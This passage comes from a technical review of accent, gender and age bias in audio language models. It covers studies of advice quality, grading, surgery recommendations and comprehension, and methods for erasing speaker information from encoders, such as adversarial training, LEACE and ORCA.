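The models also differed greatly in how often they gave poor advice, regardless of the speaker. The judge gave 879 replies a score of 1 or 2. OmniVinci wrote 568 of them, or 59 percent of all its replies, while LFM2-Audio wrote 307 and Qwen3-Omni wrote 4. (The paper attributes 97 percent of the poor replies to OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio, but its own counts give 99.5 percent.) Most of the poor replies were vague rather than wrong, and their median length was 269 characters, compared with 517 for replies rated 4 or 5. The Eastern European woman received poor replies 41.7 percent of the time, and the Southern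 British woman 25.0 percent.

Average helpfulness differed most between accents in LFM2-Audio, by 0.59 points, and mishearing is a serious alternative explanation for this gap. The model's average was highest for Southern British voices and lowest for Eastern European voices, and its word error rates for them were 15.1 and 57.4 percent respectively. However, its error rate was even higher for Indian English, which did not have the lowest average helpfulness. OmniVinci transcribed all six accents about equally well, so its poor replies are harder to attribute to misheard words. In Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models, the accents differed by only 0.14 points.

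Székely (2026) distinguishes low-effort or off-topic replies from biased content in replies that otherwise make sense. A helpfulness score combines these two problems. The differences in *The Voice Behind the Words* are mostly of the first kind. A person who gets three vague sentences about asking for a raise cannot know that another caller got a plan.

None of the three models was good at naming the accents. They were right 35 times out of 180, or 19.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing, and they answered "Mainstream US English" 171 times. LFM2-Audio could not name the speaker's gender better than chance either, yet its replies varied most between accents. Qwen3-Omni named gender correctly 98.3 percent of the time, and its replies varied least. An auditor who skipped every model that cannot name an accent would have missed the largest differences. The result is also consistent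 with the models responding to something less social than accent, such as the speed or clarity of a cloned voice.

### Marks for the same script

A low mark in an interview or a language test is harder to ignore than a vague reply, because it can lose someone a job or a place on a course. In *The Cost of Sounding Different* (October 2026), Ahia and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni score the same scripts in five accents. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Accent bias*, for the news site GeekWire, that the Google and OpenAI models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers.

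Whether a lower mark is a fault depends on what the mark is for. Assessors often grade content and delivery separately. If w stands for the words and s for the sound, the two marks should depend on different things:

content = f(w)

delivery = g(w, s)

When everyone reads the same script, w is fixed, so a correct content mark cannot vary between speakers and any consistent difference is an error, whatever one thinks a good accent is. Delivery marks may properly vary, because one reader may pause in the wrong places or swallow the ends of words. They can also penalise an accent that listeners understand well, but a researcher needs an independent measure of how clear each reading was to establish that. A lower content mark for identical words is therefore stronger evidence of unfairness than a lower delivery mark.

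The content mark could also be lower because the model misheard some words and so graded a worse answer than the one the speaker gave. People can make a similar mistake. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. A mark lowered by mishearing would still be unfair to the speaker, but the developer would have to fix the speech recognition rather than the grading.

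The delivery mark can also affect the content mark. A language model writes its marks one after another, so if it has just written a 5 for delivery, it predicts the content mark from text that includes that 5. Human examiners have a similar bias, known as the halo effect. Asking the model for the content mark alone, in a separate conversation, prevents the delivery mark from affecting it.

Grading transcripts as well as recordings helps to separate the effect of misheard words from that of the speaker's voice. Suppose a model grades recordings of the same script and gives the content 7.5 in an American accent and 7.1 in a Nigerian one. When it grades its own transcripts of those recordings, it gives 7.5 and 7.4. Misheard words would then account for roughly 0.1 of the 0.4-point gap, and the sound of the voice for most of the rest.

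A small difference in average marks can produce a large difference in outcomes. For example, two groups' marks might each have a standard deviation of 1, with the second group's average 0.3 lower. If the pass mark equals the first group's average, 50 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second pass. If the pass mark is raised so that only the top 10 percent of the first group pass, 5.7 percent of the second do, which makes candidates in the second group over 40 percent less likely to pass than those in the first. The difference would be much smaller if an employer used the marks only to find very weak candidates.

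*VIBE* found little accent effect when models reviewed job candidates, but it compared non-native accents only with one another. Ahia and colleagues included American and British speakers, so they could detect a penalty shared by several other accents.

They also compared synthetic voices with recordings of 52 people, and the gap between accents was wider in the human recordings. One explanation is that synthetic accents are often weak. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), listeners heard stock voices that were supposed to match their own accents. For ElevenLabs voices, all the listeners agreed with the American label and 82 percent with the British one, but only 12 percent agreed with the Indian label and 10 percent with the African one. If a synthetic "Nigerian" voice sounds barely Nigerian, a model that penalises Nigerian accents will penalise it only slightly. Voice cloning also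 tends to weaken regional Mandarin accents, which is consistent with this explanation.

The human recordings include about ten speakers per accent, a far better sample than two, but they may instead overstate the gap. All 52 people read the same script, but their timing differed, and some may read English aloud less fluently or have worse microphones. If those differences correlate with accent, they widen the gap even though they aren't part of the accent. They matter most for delivery marks, where hesitant reading is a fair reason to deduct points. They don't justify lower content marks, though they may help explain the gap.

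### Surgery recommendations from a recorded case

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, asked six models whether a patient needed surgery. They took 170 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of patient profiles with lists of possible diagnoses, and generated each case in 36 synthetic voices based on only 16 speakers. Twelve voices came from Common Voice contributors, split evenly between men and women and between people in their twenties and people aged 60 or over. The other 24 came from four young speakers, each in six styles such as happy, sad and whispered.

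The researchers synthesised each case sentence by sentence because long passages sounded bad. They made three versions of every sentence and kept the one that Whisper transcribed best. The models could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and only "yes" counted as a recommendation.

The first comparison is between ways of presenting the same case. The table gives the share of cases in which each model recommended surgery when it answered directly.

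| Model | Original text | Transcript of the recording | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 26.5% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 21.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 53.9% | 26.5% | 88.8% |

DeSTA2.5-Audio recommended surgery in 53.9 percent of cases when they were given as text and 88.8 percent when the same cases were given as speech. For GPT-4o-mini-audio, the rate fell from 26.5 percent with text to 5.3 percent with speech. Such changes could occur even if a model treated every speaker alike, so they do not show an effect of the voice, although Tam and Chen attribute them to how the voice sounds.

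If the recogniser's mistakes caused the change from text to audio, the results from its transcripts should resemble the audio results. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, surgery recommendations rose with audio but fell with transcripts, from 53.9 percent for the original text to 26.5 percent. The recogniser's errors therefore do not explain why that model recommended surgery so often after hearing a case.

*MedVoiceBias* describes the transcript results as intermediate, but only GPT-4o-mini-audio's transcript result lies between its text and audio results. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's surgery recommendation rate fell from 97.6 percent with the original text to 14.8 percent with transcripts, which averaged about six wrong words in a hundred. A few errors in symptoms are unlikely to reverse so many decisions. Since the model recommended surgery in almost every case with the original text, it may have been responding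 to some feature of the prompt, such as layout or punctuation, that a transcript changes.

Comparing groups of voices gives more information about the speaker. The next table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points, both when the model answered directly and when it first worked out a likely disease.

| Model | Men minus women, direct | Men minus women, with reasoning | Young minus old, direct | Young minus old, with reasoning |
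|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 3.5 | 1.9 | 11.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −1.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 9.8 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 1.7 |

The gender gap was significant in three of the six models for direct answers. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the largest gap, recommending surgery for 93.5 percent of men's recordings and 83.7 percent of women's. This 9.8-point difference is less than a third of the model's 34.9-point change from text to speech.

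The largest age gap was 11.8 points, in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which recommended surgery for 85.3 percent of young voices and 73.5 percent of old ones. The recordings also differed in length and word error rate. The older voices averaged 42.4 seconds per case with an error rate of 8.9 percent, and the younger ones averaged 34.0 seconds with an error rate of 6.1 percent. Length could matter especially for DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose Whisper encoder accepts 30 seconds at a time. Unless the software split the recordings, the model would have missed about four seconds of the average young patient's case and twelve of the average old patient's.

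Fisher's exact test, which Tam and Chen used throughout, also treats every recording as independent. With only six older speakers, one unusual clone could produce much of an age gap.

### Where the paper's numbers disagree

Some of the disagreements within *MedVoiceBias* are small. In the text, DeSTA2.5-Audio's rates are 92.5 percent for men and 84.5 percent for women, a gap of 8.0 points instead of 9.8. The models' accuracy in recognising age ranges from 32.6 to 85.7 percent in the text, but from 57.4 to 66.1 percent in the table if GPT-4o-mini-audio is excluded. That model scored zero for both age and gender, presumably because it declined to answer.

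A larger problem is that the overall audio rates are inconsistent with the group rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash reportedly recommended surgery for 31.8 percent of recordings, but for only 25.3 percent of young voices, 17.9 percent of old ones, 19.7 percent of men's and 18.8 percent of women's. An average cannot be higher than all the numbers that go into it. The same inconsistency appears with direct answers in two other models, and with reasoning in all six. The tables must describe different sets of recordings or count the answers differently.

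This matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash because one table implies that the model recommended surgery more often with speech than with text, and the other implies the reverse. DeSTA2.5-Audio's increase still holds, since even its lowest group rate, 83.7 percent, is about 30 percentage points above its rate for text. The gaps between groups should also be less affected, if both groups in each pair were counted the same way.

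The paper is also inconsistent about emotion. Its abstract says the experiment detected no effect of emotion, while its conclusion says emotional expression amplified the bias. The data fit the abstract better. Most models' rates hardly changed between the six styles, but most models also recognised at most 17 percent of the emotions, so they may not have registered them. DeSTA2.5-Audio recognised 40.5 percent, and its rate ranged from 84.7 percent for happy speech to 92.5 percent for sad speech.

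### When age or sex is a medical reason

A patient's sex or age can properly affect a decision about surgery, so a difference in recommendations between patients is not always a fault. Tam and Chen note that women have some operations more often because they more often have conditions such as gallbladder inflammation. Age can also change the risk of an operation, although Tam and Chen warn against using it as a stand-in for frailty.

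The voice, however, is a poor source for a patient's age or gender. When the researchers checked 200 Common Voice profiles, the age listeners perceived differed from the speaker's own report in 18 percent of cases, and the perceived gender differed in 5 percent. The researchers excluded these speakers, but a hospital could not exclude such patients. A medical system can take a patient's age from the record or ask for it, so also inferring it from the voice would only add a chance of error.

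The recommendation rates also do not show which patients the models treated worse, because Tam and Chen tested the accuracy of the surgery decisions only on text. If half the operations that DeSTA2.5-Audio recommended were unnecessary, men would be at a disadvantage because they received more recommendations.

### The effect of reasoning before answering

In the second version of the test, the models had to name a possible disease before deciding about surgery, and none of the gender gaps was significant. The gap for DeSTA2.5-Audio shrank from 9.8 to 2.0 points. Its overall rate also fell steeply, which alone could narrow the gap, but the log odds ratio between men and women fell too, from about 1.03 to 0.13.

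Tam and Chen slightly overstate their results when they conclude that reasoning eliminated gender bias. With 1,000 to 1,700 recordings per gender, a 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the results are consistent with either a small remaining gender effect or none. Three models also had no significant gap to begin with.

With reasoning, the number of models with a significant age gap rose from four to five. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was almost the same with reasoning (7.6 points) as without (7.4), while the gaps for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and DeSTA2.5-Audio reversed direction. According to the paper's text, the average size of the gap fell from 4.9 to 3.7 points, but the table gives 4.0 instead of 4.9, which would make the reduction only 0.3 points.

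One mechanism could produce both results. When a model reasons in writing, it turns parts of the recording into text, and its final answer then draws on both that text and the audio. If it writes "sudden pain in the lower right abdomen", the symptoms gain influence relative to the voice. But if it writes "elderly patient", it has put a cue from the voice into text. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, written claims about a speaker influenced Qwen2-Audio far more than sound did, so an age mentioned in the reasoning could count for more than an age only heard in the voice.

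Tam and Chen similarly suggest that reasoning activates rules of thumb about age and surgical risk. A researcher could test this by counting how often the reasoning mentions the patient's age or sex, then deleting those mentions and letting the model finish its answer from the edited reasoning. If the age gap shrank, the mentions would be part of the cause.

Reasoning also brought most models' answers to speech closer to their answers to text. The average difference across the six models shrank from 15.4 to 4.3 points. It grew in the two Gemini models, from 0.6 to 1.1 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 4.2 to 11.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the audio rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash are doubtful because the tables conflict.

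*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* found that reasoning did make Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to general knowledge questions agree more often between men's and women's voices and between accents. Those questions have one correct answer, and reasoning leads towards it whoever is asking. A decision about surgery leaves more room for the model to treat the patient's apparent age as relevant. Step-by-step reasoning thus seems to help most where the speaker obviously doesn't matter. It also adds a delay that developers may not want in a spoken conversation.

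### Newer voice models

The three main studies tested 11 models between them, and at least eight of these have newer relatives.

| Study | Models with newer relatives | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| *MedVoiceBias* (November 2025) | GPT-4o-mini-audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 7B | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
| *The Voice Behind the Words* (March 2026) | Qwen3-Omni | LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci |
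| *The Cost of Sounding Different* (October 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5, Qwen3-Omni | |

Qwen3.5-Omni has replaced Qwen3-Omni. Among commercial models, *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the most recent audio models in their families as of June 2026. Two studies have tested models of that generation for differences between voices, and both point to comprehension as the main problem.

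Shamsaie and Modarressi found the larger effect in their September 2026 audit, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They generated recordings of 120 short texts in four speaking styles and 24 synthetic voices, combining two genders, three age groups and four accents. They played the recordings to GPT-realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and asked a comprehension question about each text.

| Accent | GPT-realtime-2, correct | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, correct |
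|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models got nearly twice as many questions wrong for the Mandarin-accented voices as for the American ones. The gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 points were significant in a permutation test that kept each voice's answers together. Each accent had six voices, so this is better evidence about accents than a comparison of single speakers. The age gaps were smaller, at 3.2 and 2.5 points. The models also recognised the speaking style correctly 6.2 and 5.1 points more often in women's voices than in men's.

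These are clear faults, because each question had a right answer that did not depend on the voice. But the simplest explanation is that the models understood some accents less well, as speech recognisers do, so the faults do not show that either model judged the speakers differently.

A second possible cause is the synthesis program, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which produced all 24 voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the gap can't come only from Google's model processing Google's voices, because it also appears in OpenAI's model. They are right, but an unnatural imitation of a Mandarin accent could cause errors in both models. The researchers regenerated any recording with a word error rate above 5 percent, which makes badly garbled words less likely.

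They also measured how much the whole reply changed with the voice. Let d be the average distance between two replies, calculated from the reply's words and from the pitch, loudness and speed of its speech. Subtracting the distance between replies to two recordings of the same text in the same voice and style removes random variation:

R = (d_different voices − d_same voice) / (d_different texts − d_same voice)

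R is 0 if the voice has no effect on the reply and 1 if changing the voice matters as much as changing the text. It was 0.23 for GPT-realtime-2 and 0.19 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, so the voice still affects replies in newer models. But R would also rise if a model spoke more slowly to someone who sounds old or misheard one of the voices, so it does not measure unfairness.

*RedVox* used real voices but provides less evidence on accent. Savoldi and colleagues had volunteers record harmful or stereotyped requests in five languages and tested whether eight models would go along with them. The English recordings came from 18 people, some of them proficient non-native speakers. The difference between native and non-native speakers was negligible or not significant in five of the eight models, and there was no systematic difference between men and women.

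GPT-realtime-2 showed the strongest accent effect. It more often gave non-native speakers a harmless answer to something they had not asked, which the researchers interpret as poor understanding. Overall, 9.9 percent of its replies were safe only because it had misunderstood the request, compared with 0.3 and 1.2 percent for the two Gemini models.

The five weak or absent effects are not strong evidence of equal treatment. Each person recorded about 30 requests of their own instead of reading a shared script, so the comparison mixes differences between speakers with differences between requests. The comparison could also have missed a moderate accent effect because it included only 18 speakers.

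Neither study tested the newer models on the kinds of judgement examined in *MedVoiceBias* and *The Cost of Sounding Different*. Their results make it likely that the mid-2026 models are still less accurate for speakers with some accents. They do not show whether GPT-realtime-2 or Gemini 3.1 would give a Nigerian candidate a lower content mark for the same answer, or recommend surgery more often for a man.

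## Removing or restricting speaker information

A developer who finds a voice effect must first decide whether the model should have ignored the voice. That depends on whether the speaker's attribute matters for the right answer and whether the voice indicates that attribute reliably enough.

### When a voice effect is a fault

The English sentence "I am a doctor" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but a Spanish translation needs either *médico* or *médica*. French and Italian require the same choice for many nouns, adjectives and participles. A translation system therefore has to use the speaker's voice, fall back on a default, rephrase the sentence or ask.

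Conti and colleagues, in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (November 2025), examined how two kinds of speech translation model choose between feminine and masculine forms. They used natural speech with reference translations that follow each speaker's gender identity. A Transformer from 2020 chose the right form for 77 to 81 percent of feminine terms and 91 to 94 percent of masculine ones, depending on the target language. Conformers from 2024 got fewer than half of the feminine terms right.

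The researchers measured the models' default by replacing the encoder's output with zeros and checking which form the decoder preferred. The masculine form made up about 70 percent of the relevant words in the training data, and the Transformer's decoder gave it 74 to 81 percent of the probability. The audio often overrode this default. The decoder alone preferred the masculine form for 70 to 78 percent of the terms that the complete Transformer made feminine.

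If the encoder hid the speaker's gender, this translator would therefore probably do worse for women, because it would default to masculine forms. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the zeros removed the words as well as the voice.

The researchers also hid parts of the spectrogram to see which ones changed the chosen form. The most influential frequencies were between 350 and 2,500 hertz, above the pitch range and around the first two formants. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every set of hidden features that reversed a choice included some from the pitch range. But a remedy that changes only pitch would probably leave much of the gender information in place.

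The word "I" scored highest more often than any other word, which suggests that the models use it to link a gendered term to the person speaking. But "I" and related words such as "my" scored highest in only 24 to 35 percent of the Transformer's reversed choices, so this link is only part of the explanation.

The correct translation depends on the speaker's gender, but the voice is an unreliable way to determine it. Conti and colleagues do not recommend inferring gender from the voice, because this harms people whose voices don't match expectations. Letting users state their gender in a setting would be more reliable, and a gender-neutral translation doesn't require knowing it.

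In hiring, gender is no reason to change a candidate's score, even if the model guesses it correctly. He and colleagues repeated their GPT-4o promotion test with a makeup salesperson instead of a construction worker. The model recommended promotion for 45 percent of the male voices and 26 percent of the female voices. The test used only 43 voices, so that gap could easily be due to chance, but a real gap in either direction would be a fault.

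When a caller to a helpline says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, the voice contains information that the words leave out, and a model that ignored it would give a worse answer. However, according to He and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in education, with narrow exceptions such as medical uses.

### Giving the language model only a transcript

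A cascade is the simplest way to remove the voice, but its answers depend on the speech recogniser. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite a test in which five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that, in automatically scored job interviews, commercial recognisers also transcribe second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. A cascade could therefore replace a bias against a candidate's voice with a bias caused by transcription errors.

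The language model can still respond to a candidate's dialect, as in "I been working here ten years". A recogniser that changed the sentence to standard English would hide the dialect but also change what the candidate said.

A transcript doesn't show that a caller's voice shakes when they say "I'm fine". A developer could add a short description from a separate classifier, such as "the speaker sounds upset", much as Peng and Nuchged did to create their reference condition. Developers can read and record these descriptions, and block any that mention gender. But a wrong description could do more harm than a faint cue in the audio, since Banerjee and colleagues found that models rely far more on written claims about a speaker than on the sound.

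### Training the encoder to hide gender

Adversarial training keeps the audio but changes the encoder. A small classifier learns to predict the speaker's gender from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A second loss, calculated from the language model's answers, discourages the encoder from discarding useful information. Al Ali and colleagues used this method to produce the models whose stereotyping fell in the forced-choice test. If L_gender is the classifier's loss and L_LM is the language model's, the two networks have these objectives:

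classifier: minimise L_gender

encoder: minimise γL_LM − αL_gender

The positive numbers γ and α set the balance between keeping general ability and hiding gender. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier lets a single backward pass train both. The layer passes the encoder's vectors to the classifier unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −α on the way back. The same error signal therefore trains the classifier to predict gender and the encoder to hide it.

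Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of men and women. If the classifier always gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If it cannot extract gender from the encoder's output, the lowest loss it can achieve is ln 2 = 0.69, by giving each gender a probability of 0.5. The encoder can briefly push the loss higher by causing wrong predictions, but the classifier then learns to reverse them. Ideally, the loss settles near 0.69.

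The method extends to several attributes. *ROMPAR* (2026), a study of Romanian speech recognition, subtracts a separate weighted loss for each of age, dialect and gender.

Al Ali and colleagues trained only the encoders, using 4,000 recordings with questions and answers about audio. They then measured general audio understanding on the MMAU benchmark, excluding its questions about gender. For comparison, they shifted every recording to a median pitch of 144 hertz.

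| Model | MMAU score, original | After pitch shifting | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 42.1% | 36.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 75.0% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 75.3% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

Pitch shifting reduced performance more in every model and hid gender less effectively in Qwen3-Omni, which still identified the speaker's gender correctly 66.2 percent of the time. This fits the evidence from translation that formants also convey gender. The scores after adversarial training are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings and chose the versions with the best MMAU scores among those that could no longer identify gender reliably.

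The training had other side effects. Qwen3-Omni reached near-chance accuracy by answering "female" for 95.5 percent of voices. Nemotron began to choose stereotypically feminine terms more often for both men and women. Its use of the masculine term fell from 52 to 42 percent for men and from 46 to 38 percent for women, which narrowed the gap between them from 6 percentage points to 4.

Nemotron still used the correct pronoun in 72 percent of its descriptions of speakers, so its encoder had not lost all gender information. One possible reason is that the classifier received only the average of each recording's vectors, while the language model received the vectors separately. Gender could be undetectable in the average but still detectable in how the vectors change over time. A researcher could check this by freezing the finished encoder and training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on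 its full output.

### Projecting out a direction

Linear erasure needs no further training of the encoder. It finds a direction in the encoder's vectors that corresponds to gender and removes each vector's component along it. For a direction d, the formula is

h′ = h − [(h · d) / (d · d)] d

The choice of direction matters. In the earlier linear probe example, two speakers had the average vectors (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), and the probe used the weights (4, −2). Suppose these two vectors are now the averages for women and men.

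| | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Without the probe's direction, (4, −2) | (0.32, 0.64) | (0.36, 0.72) |
| Without the difference between the averages, (0.4, −0.3) | (0.456, 0.608) | (0.456, 0.608) |

Removing the probe's own direction makes the old probe give both averages the same score, but a new probe could still separate them by checking whether the first number is above 0.34. Removing the difference between the averages instead makes them identical. If two groups have the same average vector, no linear probe can predict the group better than it could by ignoring the vectors.

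A method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction that correlates with gender after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied LEACE to each layer in turn of wav2vec2 and HuBERT encoders fine-tuned for transcription. In the early layers, a linear probe found almost no gender information right after erasure, but the next layer restored nearly all of it. Nonlinear probes showed that the erased vectors still contained gender in a nonlinear form, which the next layer could convert back to a linear one. The last two layers could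 not restore the gender information.

The effect on transcription, which the researchers describe as minimal, was minimal only for wav2vec2. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 2.76 to 2.77 percent, while HuBERT's rose from 2.07 to 2.90 percent, or about 40 percent more errors. On TIMIT, the rates rose from 23.96 to 24.18 percent for wav2vec2 and from 19.23 to 21.57 percent for HuBERT.

These results may not hold for an audio language model. In the two recognisers, only a linear step follows the last encoder layer, so linear erasure there stops them from using gender. In an audio language model, dozens of nonlinear layers follow, and they could recover gender as the early encoder layers did.

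Erasure can also fail for new speakers. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) used LEACE to remove speaker identity from one HuBERT layer. A speaker probe did no better than guessing when LEACE was fitted on the same 40 speakers the probe was trained on, but much of the speaker information remained when LEACE was fitted on 40 other people.

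Fitting LEACE on 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Removing more dimensions helped more, but eventually damaged information about the speech sounds. Gender should be easier to remove than identity, because new speakers usually belong to groups already represented in the fitting data. However, the study did not test this in speech, and LEACE also left some gender information in a text model that had been trained further.

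### Nonlinear erasure

Nonlinear methods aim to remove an attribute in whatever form it takes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use two networks. An encoder turns a vector x into an erased version z, and a decoder has to rebuild x from z and the attribute's label c. The loss is

L = average of ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures statistical dependence and, with suitable settings, is zero only when z and c are independent. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so z only needs to contain the other information that helps rebuild x.

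The researchers prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, z keeps as much information about x as any version of x with the attribute erased could. The proof also assumes that the rest of the information in x is independent of the attribute. Training reaches these conditions only approximately.

In a test on written biographies, the method reduced a classifier's accuracy in predicting gender to about 56 percent, while another classifier still predicted the person's profession with 74 percent accuracy. When two versions of Obliviator, another recent nonlinear method, reduced gender accuracy to the same level, accuracy on profession was 56 and 61 percent.

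All of these tests used text models. Applying the method to speech would require erasing an attribute from a whole sequence of vectors, and the independence assumption may not hold. For example, if the women in a dataset speak faster than the men, speed is a clue to gender, so the method can't both keep speed and fully hide gender.

A researcher could also use the decoder for testing, by rebuilding the vectors of a man's recording with the label "female" and checking whether the language model's answer changes. If the decoder worked well on speech, this would keep the words and timing the same without needing a second speaker.

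### Subtracting a speaker component

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, use a separate speaker-recognition network to estimate what the speaker contributes to an encoder's output. For each recording, this network produces a vector d that describes the voice. Linear regression on nearly 1,000 hours of LibriSpeech then finds the matrix A and constant b that best predict the output of WavLM, an encoder trained on unlabelled speech. The method subtracts this prediction from every vector sₜ in the recording:

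ηₜ = sₜ − (Ad + b)

Suppose a recording contains the vectors (5, 2) and (7, 1), and the predicted speaker component is (3, 1). Subtracting it gives (2, 1) and (4, 0). The second vector differs from the first by (2, −1) both before and after the subtraction. The method therefore removes only a constant shift and leaves any speaker information in how the vectors change over time.

That may be one reason the removal was incomplete. A classifier's accuracy in identifying one of 10 speakers fell from 82.3 to 55.7 percent, still above the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing. The quality of the speaker vector also mattered, since accuracy stayed at or above 65.8 percent when the researchers used either of two other speaker-recognition networks.

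Ruggiero and colleagues used the vectors to convert recordings into another person's voice, and the conversion preserved the words well. A speech recogniser's word error rate on the converted speech fell from 4.56 to 3.81 percent for one target voice and from 5.14 to 4.64 percent for the other. They did not test gender, accent or a language model's answers.

Some claims of complete removal depend on how researchers measure what remains. In *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, Li, Zhu and Li (2025) added noise to the parts of HuBERT's vectors that contributed most to identifying the speaker. By their measure, the speaker residual fell from 18.82 percent to zero, while the word error rate rose from 2.11 to 2.30 percent.

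The measure is the share of a classifier's evidence that comes from HuBERT's vectors when the classifier also receives a direct description of the speaker's voice. A score of zero means the classifier relied entirely on that description, but a new classifier given only the noisy vectors might still identify the speaker.

### Separating the voice from the words

Shamsaie and Modarressi propose keeping speaker information but separating it from the meaning of the words. They measure the overlap between the directions in which an encoder's vectors vary with the text and those in which they vary with the voice. If θ₁, …, θₘ are the angles between the two sets of directions, the leakage is

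Λ = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ) / m

The study uses m = 8. Λ is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. Λ was 0.51 for Whisper large-v3.

A linear probe with weights w treats two groups differently if its average score differs between them. The study calls this difference the disparity D and proves a lower bound on its average square:

average of D² ≥ ρ²δ²Λ / m

Here δ is the distance between the two groups' average vectors, and ρ² is the share of the probe's squared length that lies in the text directions. When δ and ρ are both 1, Whisper's leakage gives an average D² of 0.064, or a typical disparity of about 0.25. If Λ were 0.11, the typical disparity would be about 0.12.

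The proof assumes that each vector is the sum of text, voice and speaking-style components, and that both groups say the same texts in the same styles. It also averages over random probes and random differences between groups. A particular probe can do better than this average because, with eight text directions, it can use one that is perpendicular to the difference between the groups. A second bound covers the worst case, but only if the groups differ along the voice direction that overlaps most with the text.

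Across ten encoders, leakage and measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93. The researchers say this is a finding about encoders, not a tautology. But the bound becomes an equality when a probe lies entirely in the text directions. If they drew their probes and group differences as the proof describes, much of the correlation would follow from the algebra.

One proposed fix, ORCA (Orthogonal Residual Contrastive Adapter), adds a small network with 1.9 million weights to a frozen encoder. Its three outputs learn to group recordings by text, voice and style, and a penalty pushes their directions apart. Each training batch contains equal numbers of recordings from all 24 synthetic voices.

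With Whisper, ORCA reduced leakage from 0.51 to 0.11. It also reduced the gap between accents in how clearly the vectors represented the text, from 0.089 to 0.031. The score for voice information rose from 0.54 to 0.61, so ORCA made speakers easier to tell apart.

Results on real speech are more informative because ORCA's training data included the synthetic test recordings. The researchers trained a simple recogniser on WavLM's vectors and tested it on a collection of international English accents. ORCA reduced the word error rate for every accent group, from 16.1 to 14.9 percent for the best-recognised accent and from 28.7 to 23.5 percent for the worst.

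Lower leakage explains only part of this improvement. Without the balanced batches, ORCA reduced leakage in WavLM almost as much, to 0.10 instead of 0.08, but the accent gap was 0.029 instead of 0.019. Exposure to more varied voices therefore seems to help in a way that Λ does not measure.

The bound covers linear probes, as the researchers acknowledge. It does not apply to generated answers, because a language model applies many nonlinear steps and may ignore or amplify a difference in its input. It is also a lower bound, so reducing it does not limit how large the disparity can be. Even with Λ at zero, a model deciding on a promotion could use gender information from the voice directions, which ORCA deliberately preserves. ORCA may help with accents that a model understands poorly, but the study gives no evidence that it would stop a model from judging people by their voices.

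### Keeping the information but limiting its use

A developer may want a model that can recognise gender when asked but otherwise ignores it. Al Ali and colleagues tried to build one by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They trained a new copy of the original model on the original's answers to ordinary audio questions and the gender-blind model's answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten.

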